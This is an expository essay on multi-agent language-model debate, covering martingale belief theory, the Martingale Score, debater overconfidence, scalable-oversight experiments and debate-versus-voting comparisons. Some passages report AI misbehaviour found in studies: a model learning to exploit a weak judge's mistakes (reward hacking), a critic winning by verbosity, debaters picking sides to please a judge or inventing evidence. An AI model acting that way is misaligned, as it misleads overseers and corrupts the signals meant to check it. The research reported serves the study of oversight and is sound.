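The left side is the present belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs the officer might hold after looking. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* named the rule. A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs by Bayes's theorem. A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, which means that the expected next value of a belief equals its present value. If the officer expected the forecast to raise the belief to 0.6 on average, the officer would already have a reason to set it at 0.6.

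A Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of the next change in belief, although people often summarise the rule by saying otherwise. The rule requires only that the expected change be zero. An officer who starts at 90% has a 74% chance of reading a forecast that agrees, which raises the belief to about 97%, and a 26% chance of reading one that disagrees, which lowers it to about 69%. A rise is more likely, but the fall would be large enough to make the average change zero.

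This theory fits debates imperfectly because it describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the available information. Such a reasoner learns nothing from an argument that only connects facts it already knows, and much of any debate consists of such arguments. It is still sensible to expect ordinary reasoners to follow the rule, since an agent that expects another hour of argument to make it more confident should ask why it is not more confident now.

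### The same example when the hypothesis is true

Now suppose that takings really would fall. The consultant then predicts a fall with probability 0.8, and the officer's average belief after reading the forecast is

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68.$$

If takings would not fall, the officer's average belief in $H$ would be 0.32. The officer does not know whether takings would fall, and averaging over both cases gives 0.5 again.

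Good evidence always has this effect. Let $p$ be a well-calibrated Bayesian's belief before the evidence and $q$ the belief afterwards. Among all the cases in which the officer ends up at a given $q$, the hypothesis is true in a share $q$ of them, so high final beliefs are more common when $H$ is true. Working this through gives

$$E[q\mid H]=\frac{E[q^2]}{p}=p+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p}.$$

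In the example, the variance is $0.3^2=0.09$, and $0.5+0.09/0.5=0.68$. Anyone who responds correctly to real evidence must therefore move towards the truth on average, and move further the more the evidence shifts their beliefs.

A belief that stays level on average can be a good or bad sign, depending on which cases are averaged. The officer's average belief should stay level across everything the officer considers possible. But if it stays level across the cases in which $H$ is true, the officer learned nothing about $H$, however much the belief moved in individual cases.

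### A theorem about debate

The bad sign is the subject of a theorem by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. They modelled the kind of debate in which agents see each other's answers and revise their own. Each agent $i$ has a list of positive numbers, one for each of $K$ possible answers,

$$\boldsymbol\alpha_{i,t}=\bigl(\alpha^{(1)}_{i,t},\dots,\alpha^{(K)}_{i,t}\bigr),$$

which we can picture as piles of tokens. To answer in round $t$, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets, and then picks an answer with those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of its tokens. In the next round, it looks at the answers of its neighbours, which include itself, and adds one token to the matching pile for each.

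Let $p_{i,t}$ be the share of agent $i$'s tokens on the correct answer, which serves as its belief in that answer, and let $m_{i,t}$ be the average belief among its neighbours. The theorem states that

$$\text{if } m_{i,t-1}=p_{i,t-1},\ \text{ then }\ E\bigl[p_{i,t}\mid\text{all tokens in round } t-1\bigr]=p_{i,t-1}.$$

Take three identical agents that all see each other, each with three tokens on the right answer and two on a wrong one. Each answers correctly with probability 0.6, so on average 1.8 of the three answers are right, and the expected share in the next round is

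$$\frac{3+1.8}{5+3}=0.6.$$

The share does change in individual debates. There is a 22% chance that all three agents answer correctly and the share rises to 0.75, and a 6% chance that all three are wrong and it falls to 0.375. But the expected share is for the *correct* answer, so it corresponds to the officer's 0.68 and not to the officer's 0.5, and it would rise if the agents were learning about the truth. It stays level because their answers come only from beliefs they already hold in common, whereas the consultant had looked at something beyond the officer's own beliefs. The agents treat each repetition of their own opinion as new evidence.

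The proof does not depend on the tracked answer being correct, so it also applies to an agent's belief that the city should ban cars. Choi and colleagues compare their model to Pólya's urn, in which somebody repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of each colour eventually settles, but at a level that differs from run to run because early draws have the most influence. Agents of this kind could end one run of a debate firmly in favour of a ban and another firmly against it, without any argument having made the difference.

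### How much the theorem covers

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the result as neutrality under a symmetry condition, which identical agents meet if they all see each other. The condition can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and only the middle one sees both of the others, or when four are arranged in a ring. Choi and colleagues also show that when agents differ, their pooled belief can still be a martingale if they all see each other and hold equal numbers of tokens.

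A more serious restriction is that the agents in the model only count answers. In the drug dispute, an agent that reads "the reanalysis left out every patient who quit early" can think about whether this matters, but the model does not represent that reasoning. The theorem therefore shows only that counting answers does not bring identical agents closer to the truth on average. Experiments are needed to find out whether real arguments do.

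Choi and colleagues tested whether average accuracy stays level in real debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, over five rounds on seven sets of questions. They describe the results as essentially flat, and most were. Accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7% on one test of everyday reasoning and from 82.3% to 83.4% on another. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which suggests that the agents sometimes talked each other out of correct answers. In a closer check on formal logic, with agents that saw answers from only some of the others, the researchers ran the next round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The probability model thus seems a fair approximation for these agents, with some exceptions where accuracy fell. It also fits the paper's main experimental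 finding, that a majority vote on the first answers accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to debate.

The theorem also applies only when there is a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list, and concludes that debate can improve its quality. But the lack of a list shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out improvement. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their approach to free text by grouping similar replies and counting the groups. For reports on a car ban, someone would have to decide whether "ban cars, with permits" and "restrict cars, with exceptions" are the same answer.

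In two later papers, beliefs drift towards the truth because some answers count for more than others. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence and give confident answers more weight. They prove that average belief in the correct answer rises if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. In the token example, if each right answer adds two tokens and each wrong answer adds one, the expected share of correct tokens rises from 0.60 to 0.66. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that wrong answers add two tokens and right answers add one, the share falls to 0.53. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the model, which is an agent's own assessment of what the others wrote, and finds a similar upward drift when the critique favours the correct answer.

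Both results depend on a link between the agents' judgement and the truth. Zhu and colleagues trained their models to have this link by rewarding correct answers and confidence that matched correctness, which required an answer key. An evaluator of the car debate knows from these theorems what would make the exchange informative, but cannot check whether the confident agents are the correct ones.

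### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, work with the Bayesian norm instead, which makes no reference to the correct answer. They look for "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to move further in the direction one already leans. For each question $i$ in a set, they take the belief before some reasoning, $b_i$, and the change that follows, $\Delta b_i$, and fit a straight line:

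$$\Delta b_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope,

$$M=\hat\beta_1=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta b_i-\overline{\Delta b})(b_i-\overline{b})}{\sum_i(b_i-\overline{b})^2}.$$

If the starting belief does not predict the average change, the true slope is zero. With a score of 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another will have an average change in belief that is 0.05 higher on the first question than on the second. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

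Measuring the beliefs is harder than fitting the line, because models' statements about their own confidence are unreliable. He and colleagues give the written reasoning to another model, usually GPT-4o, as a list of steps with a blank for a probability at each. At each blank, this judge estimates the probability that the answer is "yes", based on that step and everything before it. An empty first step collects its starting belief. The prompt asks for the judge's own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score for a debate describes how the text changes a reader's beliefs, which may differ from what the debaters would report about their own.

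The researchers compared debate, in which two copies of a model took opposite sides, with chain of thought, in which one model reasons step by step in writing. They used questions from three sources:

- Forecasts came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events.
- Questions of value came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them.
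- For paper review, the model acted as an area chair for ICLR, a machine learning conference, and decided whether to accept a submission after reading its abstract and reviews.

They tested six models, each with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. That makes 18 combinations for each kind of question. Averaging their published scores gives this picture:

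| Questions | Average score, chain of thought | Average score, debate | Combinations in which debate scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 | 3 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 0.072 | 8 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 0.143 | 13 of 18 |

Chain of thought produced a positive score in 51 of 54 cases. Debate seems to remove the entrenchment on forecasts, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Its results on r/ChangeMyView were mixed. On paper review, debate increased entrenchment for most combinations, and 11 of its 18 scores were significantly positive. For example, GPT-4o without special instructions scored 0.073 with chain of thought and 0.189 with debate. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long exchange.

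He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, based on a regression that pools all the changes of belief. That regression may weight the three kinds of question differently from a simple average. But a council should not rely on the pooled result, because the council's question about cars involves a forecast, a dispute about values and a judgement of other people's arguments, and debate had a different effect on each.

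### Checking the score against forecasts that came true or false

A departure from the Bayesian norm matters more if it goes with worse answers. He and colleagues could test this on forecasts of events whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

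Each combination of model, instructions and reasoning method was run on more than 100 questions to get one Martingale Score and one Brier score. Forecasts were less accurate where the Martingale Score was further from zero in either direction. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. For chain of thought, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than this at a Martingale Score of zero, but worse at 0.04, a level that indicates mild entrenchment.

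He and colleagues write that they demonstrated a causal link between entrenchment and inaccuracy in forecasting, but their comparison supports only an association. A model that weighs evidence poorly might be both entrenched and inaccurate without one causing the other, although the association remained when they controlled for the model and the instructions. For paper review, they acknowledge that they did not establish the link with accuracy, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as an answer key. They could not test the link on r/ChangeMyView. Using the score on questions of value therefore means assuming that a pattern found in forecasts also holds there.

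### Ways to get a good score without reasoning well

An agent that never changes its mind has a Martingale Score of zero. If it assigns 0.9 to a series of claims that all turn out false, its Brier score is 0.81, but every $\Delta b_i$ is zero and so is the slope. Smaller changes of belief also bring the score closer to zero, and He and colleagues found that debate changed beliefs less than chain of thought did. Some of debate's advantage on forecasts could therefore come from smaller changes in the judge's beliefs rather than more sensible ones.

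The agents in Choi and colleagues' model would also get an ideal score. Their beliefs change, but the average change is zero whatever the starting belief, so the expected slope is zero. The Martingale Score therefore cannot distinguish a debate in which agents respond correctly to good evidence from one in which they only echo each other at random.

Errors in reading the beliefs can also hide entrenchment. Suppose the judge reads a belief of 0.6 as 0.7 and then reads the next one correctly. The recorded starting point is too high, and the recorded change is too low by the same amount. Over many questions, such errors produce a negative slope. If random error accounts for 10% of the variation in the recorded starting beliefs, a perfectly rational reasoner will show a slope of about −0.10, which is more than enough to mask the average entrenchment in forecasts.

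He and colleagues found that GPT-4o's readings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers, on 20 and 18 problems. They conclude that bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain their results. But correlations of this size still allow for a lot of random error. Only errors that change from one step to the next produce the negative slope, and the comparison does not show how large those are. Such errors lower the score, so they make the positive results for chain of thought more convincing and the near-zero results for debate on forecasts less convincing.

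Other problems can make good reasoning look bad. Suppose a cautious agent starts at 0.6 on every true claim and 0.4 on every false one, and good arguments then move it to 0.9 and 0.1. Its Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.01, yet its Martingale Score is 3, which would count as extreme entrenchment. The fault was in the agent's overly cautious starting beliefs, not in how it responded to the arguments. The judge could cause a similar error because it receives the whole list of steps at once. If its early readings lean towards the conclusion it has already seen, even a rational reasoner will get a positive score.

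Finally, the score describes a set of questions, not a single debate. One debate gives one starting belief and one change, and you can't fit a slope to one point. If Monday's debate moved a reader from 0.6 to 0.8 in favour of the ban, this might be entrenchment or a proper response to strong arguments. Because it is hard to tell a biased change from a justified one in any single case, He and colleagues define entrenchment as a statistical property. They do not discuss the agent that never changes its belief or the effect of random error on the slope.

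### What one debate can reveal

A single record of changing beliefs has some use. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property to test whether someone changes their mind too much. If $\pi_t$ is the belief at time $t$, they define total movement as the sum of the squared changes, $\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2$, and remaining uncertainty as $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The officer who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has a movement of 0.09, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

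A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25, which cannot fall below zero, so their total movement will rarely be large. Augenblick and Rabin show that it exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then swings four times between 0.9 and 0.1 reaches 2.72. An evaluator could reasonably conclude from that one debate that the agent was reacting too strongly to whoever spoke last, provided the swings were not errors in measuring its beliefs.

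The test does not work in the other direction, because an agent that changes its belief little or not at all in one debate may have heard no good reason to change it. To detect stubbornness, an evaluator needs many debates in which the agent heard good evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin also explain why no single test of this kind is enough. The martingale property implies that a Bayesian's next change in belief averages zero whatever the earlier beliefs were, so a researcher can test it against any feature of those beliefs. Each test catches some errors and misses others. The Martingale Score tests whether changes depend on the starting belief. If every belief rises by ten points, the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs the rise and the score is zero.

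### Debaters who grow more confident of winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found a general rise of this kind. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each debate, both sides gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

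Only one side can win, so the chances the two sides give themselves should add up to 100% in every round, an average of 50%. An evaluator can apply this standard without knowing who won. Average confidence was 72.9% after the openings and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, in case each model's confidence came from believing it was the better debater. Models that were told their opponent was equally capable still became more confident of winning, going from 64.1% to 75.2%. Models that were told their chance of winning was exactly 50% began at 50.0% on average and ended at 57.1%. This last result is the clearest evidence of a faulty change of belief, because the models started at the right average and moved away from it.

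The timing of the confidence ratings may explain part of the rise. Each model gave its rating just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest points had not yet been answered. A rational debater would allow for the coming reply. The models did somewhat better when prompted to consider why their opponent could win as well as why they would, with average confidence rising only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

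These figures measure confidence in winning, not belief in the motion. A model that has to defend a car ban could expect to win while considering the ban a mistake. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Still, the finding suggests a risk in giving confident answers more weight, as Zhu and colleagues propose. If confidence rises simply because an agent has spoken again, the agent arguing for the shopkeepers could gain influence in each round without finding a better argument.

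## Experiments on questions whose answers are withheld

If the agent arguing for the shopkeepers grows more confident in every round, it may persuade the judge, but the tests from probability theory cannot show whether the judge's new belief is true. To find out, researchers hold debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. The judge is then in much the same position as the council, but the researchers can count how often the judge is right. If judges are usually right, researchers take this as evidence that debate would also help with questions nobody can check.

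Irving and colleagues tried this on a small scale when they proposed debate in 2018. Their judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The program recognised 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters revealed.

### Judges who lack the evidence

The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used people and harder questions. Nineteen participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about the plots of science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story. The judge had not, and saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Each debater defended one of two answers. After every round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for more.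 The judge's score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge continued. For a judge at 80%, another round had to raise the correct answer to about 83% to be worth its cost. The results therefore describe judges with limited patience, which a council would also have.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single consultant, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the human consultancies they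 got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests that more skilled arguers would make the first kind of error rarer and the second more common.

Two studies from 2024 used models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden stories and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters had been optimised to persuade. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks, such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on those tasks. A debater that has read a hidden story can help the judge just by quoting it. The council can read the same traffic model and sales figures as its agents,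 so its situation is closer to the tasks with nothing hidden.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps such judges. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither debater had to defend an assigned position. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely noting them. For example, a critic might name an input on which the code fails, which the judge could then work through. Later rebuttals added no measurable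 improvement.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. The council could read transcripts to see whether its judge checks objections, but it could not tell whether the critic recognises bad transport policies better than the judge does, because that comparison requires an answer key.

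Debate may also keep a judge reliable while a model is trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model judge as rewards. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

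The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that need this kind of training, but they tested only mathematics, where they could compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers. Anyone who trained agents on car bans would see the rewards rise without knowing whether the policies were improving.

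### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people have prior opinions about cars, but almost nobody has one about the plot of an obscure story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagreed strongly, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

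Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge then answered again. The analysis covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

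| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, but the figures it gives, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the groups differed in how they responded to the consultant. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could also be due to chance.

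The experiment shows a moderate benefit from debate and a large danger in hearing only one side from an adviser who may have been assigned a wrong answer to defend. How much debate helps depends on how often the consultant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the earlier comparisons also used consultants who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A council whose usual adviser is right nine times out of ten would gain less by switching to debate.

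Rahman and colleagues also checked whether judges knew how much to trust their own answers. The judges' Brier score was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Judges were most overconfident when they felt surest. Model judges given the background and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a persona.

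A larger experiment found a similar pattern for people but a less encouraging one for weaker AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

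These judges gained 16 points, compared with Rahman's seven, but they began below the 50% that guessing would give. Replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Only about 90 judges took part in this part of the experiment, so even their final accuracy of 57.6% could be the result of guessing. The evidence is stronger for small groups of judges who voted after reading the debate, with confident votes given more weight. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

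Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which might be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain the good results with hidden stories. It would also mean that debate helps the council less, because its members have already read the reports and made up their minds.

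### Debaters who argue against their own view

In all these experiments, lying means defending the answer that the key marks as false. But a debater can defend a false answer sincerely, and it can be insincere even when a question has no key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined insincerity directly in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its view. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

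Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge whose view was the opposite of its own, then chose which side to defend. The models often chose the side the judge was supposed to favour, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. The description was fictional, since the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective.

All four models won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told which side matched the model's view, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that insincere arguments may seem better because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate accounts,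 but they doubt that this explanation from human psychology applies to models.

A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually agreed with the sincere debater before the debate began. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was defending it, so it evidently had its own preferences. The debaters may have shared these preferences because their training was similar. A better test would have two models with opposite views defend the same side of the same question, so that only one of them was sincere.

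The study also found that when the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second in every pairing but one. This fault is unrelated to belief, and it can be recognized without knowing the right answer to a moral dilemma, because speaking order should not decide the verdict.

### Debate against a vote on the same budget

The comparisons so far set debate against a single adviser or the judge alone. The council could instead spend its money on asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. On questions with answer keys, self-consistency is the baseline that debate among cooperating agents has to beat.

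*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine separate answers. Accuracy averaged 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote across two mathematics tests and two tests of knowledge and common sense. Debate processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote because the agents reread each other's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of different models scored about one percentage point lower than a vote among the same models.

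The agents did correct each other. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities. But a vote over the same number of answers did at least as well. Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may affect other studies. Long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, so part of the transcript was lost without warning. Before they corrected this, debate seemed to score 1.8 points lower than the vote.

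Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested two styles of debate on seven sets of text questions. The collaborative style is the one that Du and colleagues introduced. In the adversarial style, one agent has to oppose the other. These are average accuracies:

| Model | One answer with written reasoning | Vote among five answers | Collaborative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
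| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 59.9% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.1% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.8% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Collaborative debate was slightly ahead of the vote for four of the five models, and adversarial debate was worse than a single answer for all of them. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found the same weakness when pairs of models looked for mistakes in other models' work. Competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their case, while those who sought consensus dropped important objections. Asking debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points produced better results than a vote on the same budget. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*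 (2026) likewise reports that a cooperative procedure beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons with weak judges.

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to say anything informative unless the judge can tell informative statements from empty ones. They prove that, in the worst case, a perfectly rational judge learns nothing from such a debate. This is consistent with Irving and colleagues' proof, which assumes that both sides play perfectly and the judge can settle the final dispute.

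In other recent comparisons, debate roughly ties with the alternatives or does worse. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by a very small average margin, with many wins and losses that nearly cancelled out. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that small models did as well or better when each reviewed its own answer alone, using less than half the computation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which no arrangement of a small model, with or without debate, matched a single answer from a model of the same family about nine times its size. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars and found that a model's own reasoning ability and the variety of models in a team mattered most for success, while the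 order of discussion and the sharing of confidence scores mattered little.

Most of these models are small. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models on purpose, because the strongest ones already answer nearly every question on these tests correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. Accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the arguments, which is part of what the council would be paying for. Nine separate answers to the question about cars might favor a ban six to three. A debate that ended in the same split would be no more accurate, but it might include a reply to the worry about disabled residents. Somebody would have to assess that reply itself to find out whether it is any good.

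### Puzzles in which rules settle the conflict

Arithmetic has answer keys, but its conclusions are not revisable. Some researchers have therefore written questions with revisable conclusions and known answers. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, did this by stating which rule wins when two conflict. One item, shortened here, runs as follows:

- **Facts:** The dog has \$3, the lion has \$48 and the frog has \$81.
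- **Rule 1:** If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's green fields.
- **Rule 2:** Whoever attacks the cat's green fields does not build a power plant near them.
- **Preference:** Rule 2 beats Rule 1.
- **Question:** Does the frog build the power plant?

The lion and the dog have \$51 together, so Rule 1 applies and supports "yes". Rule 2 would override it, but nothing in the item shows that the frog attacks the fields. The answer is therefore "yes", or "proved" in the benchmark's terms. If someone adds the fact that the frog attacks the fields, Rule 2 applies as well, and the answer changes to "disproved". In other items the facts support neither answer, and the correct reply is "unknown". A careless reader could notice that Rule 2 has priority but forget to check whether it applies.

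Language models did poorly on these puzzles in 2023. The small model that Deveci and colleagues tested gets most of them right, but it almost never revised its conclusions on Belief-R, a set of questions that Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published in 2024. A typical problem first states that if Ana has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. The natural conclusion is that she will study late. The problem then adds that if the library stays open, she will study late. A sensible reader now withdraws the conclusion because the library may be closed, even though no stated priority requires it. Following a stated priority and noticing an unstated exception are evidently different skills, and debating about cars requires the second more often.

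δ-NLI, which Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests a smaller step. The model reads a premise, a tentative conclusion and a new piece of information, and has to say whether the new information makes the conclusion more or less likely. News of the recession would fit the format, since it makes the council's conclusion about takings less likely. Human judgement supplies the key, and it covers only the effect of the new information. Nobody has to know whether takings would really fall. This makes the format easier to apply to open questions than BoardgameQA, though it does not show how much the conclusion should weaken, or what to believe once several such considerations have piled up.

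These benchmarks, like Deveci and colleagues' newer and harder ArgGYM, test one model at a time. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025) describes a four-week course project that used BoardgameQA for debates. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or two of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated each of 120 puzzles, with one copy defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Every debate took place twice, with the speakers' positions swapped.

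As a judge, Haiku improved from 45.8% when answering alone to 59.2% after debates between copies of Haiku and 67.5% after debates between copies of Sonnet. Sonnet fell from 69.2% to 55.8% and 61.3%, respectively. The author concludes that a capable model can be a poor judge because it overthinks simple chains of rules.

Most of Haiku's gain from its own debates could come from having fewer options to choose from. A model answering alone had three options, so guessing would give 33%. A debate presented two of them, one of which was correct, so guessing would give 50%. Sonnet's decline is more informative because it happened even though the debates had removed a wrong option.

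The way answers were paired may also have affected the results. When the correct answer was "disproved", the other debater always defended "unknown". A judge that preferred definite answers to "unknown" would have got all of these puzzles right, and Haiku's largest gain, 47.5 points, came on them. In a separate trial, both debaters defended wrong answers, and no judge ever found the right one. A judge that assumes it must pick one of the two sides will fail this test, however well it reasons.

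### Whether the results carry over to open questions

The best argument for relying on such experiments is that they can expose a bad judge. If long critiques or the last speech sway a judge when there is a correct answer, they would probably also do so when there is none. The second speaker did have an advantage in the experiment on moral dilemmas. Failure in these experiments is therefore stronger evidence about how a judge will do on questions without correct answers than success is. A judge who fails on the COVID-19 claims should not be deciding about cars, but doing well on those claims is not enough to qualify a judge.

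To count success as evidence, one has to assume that open debates resemble the tested ones, and they differ in two important ways. The experimenter usually makes sure that one debater is right and the other wrong. Suppose that a judge picks the right side 84% of the time under these conditions, as in the human debates about stories. If neither side is right on a share $r$ of open questions, a judge who has to choose between them will be right at most

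$$0.84\,(1-r)$$

of the time. With $r=0.25$, that is 63%. The council does not know $r$. The best policy might be a ban on Saturdays only, which neither debater proposed.

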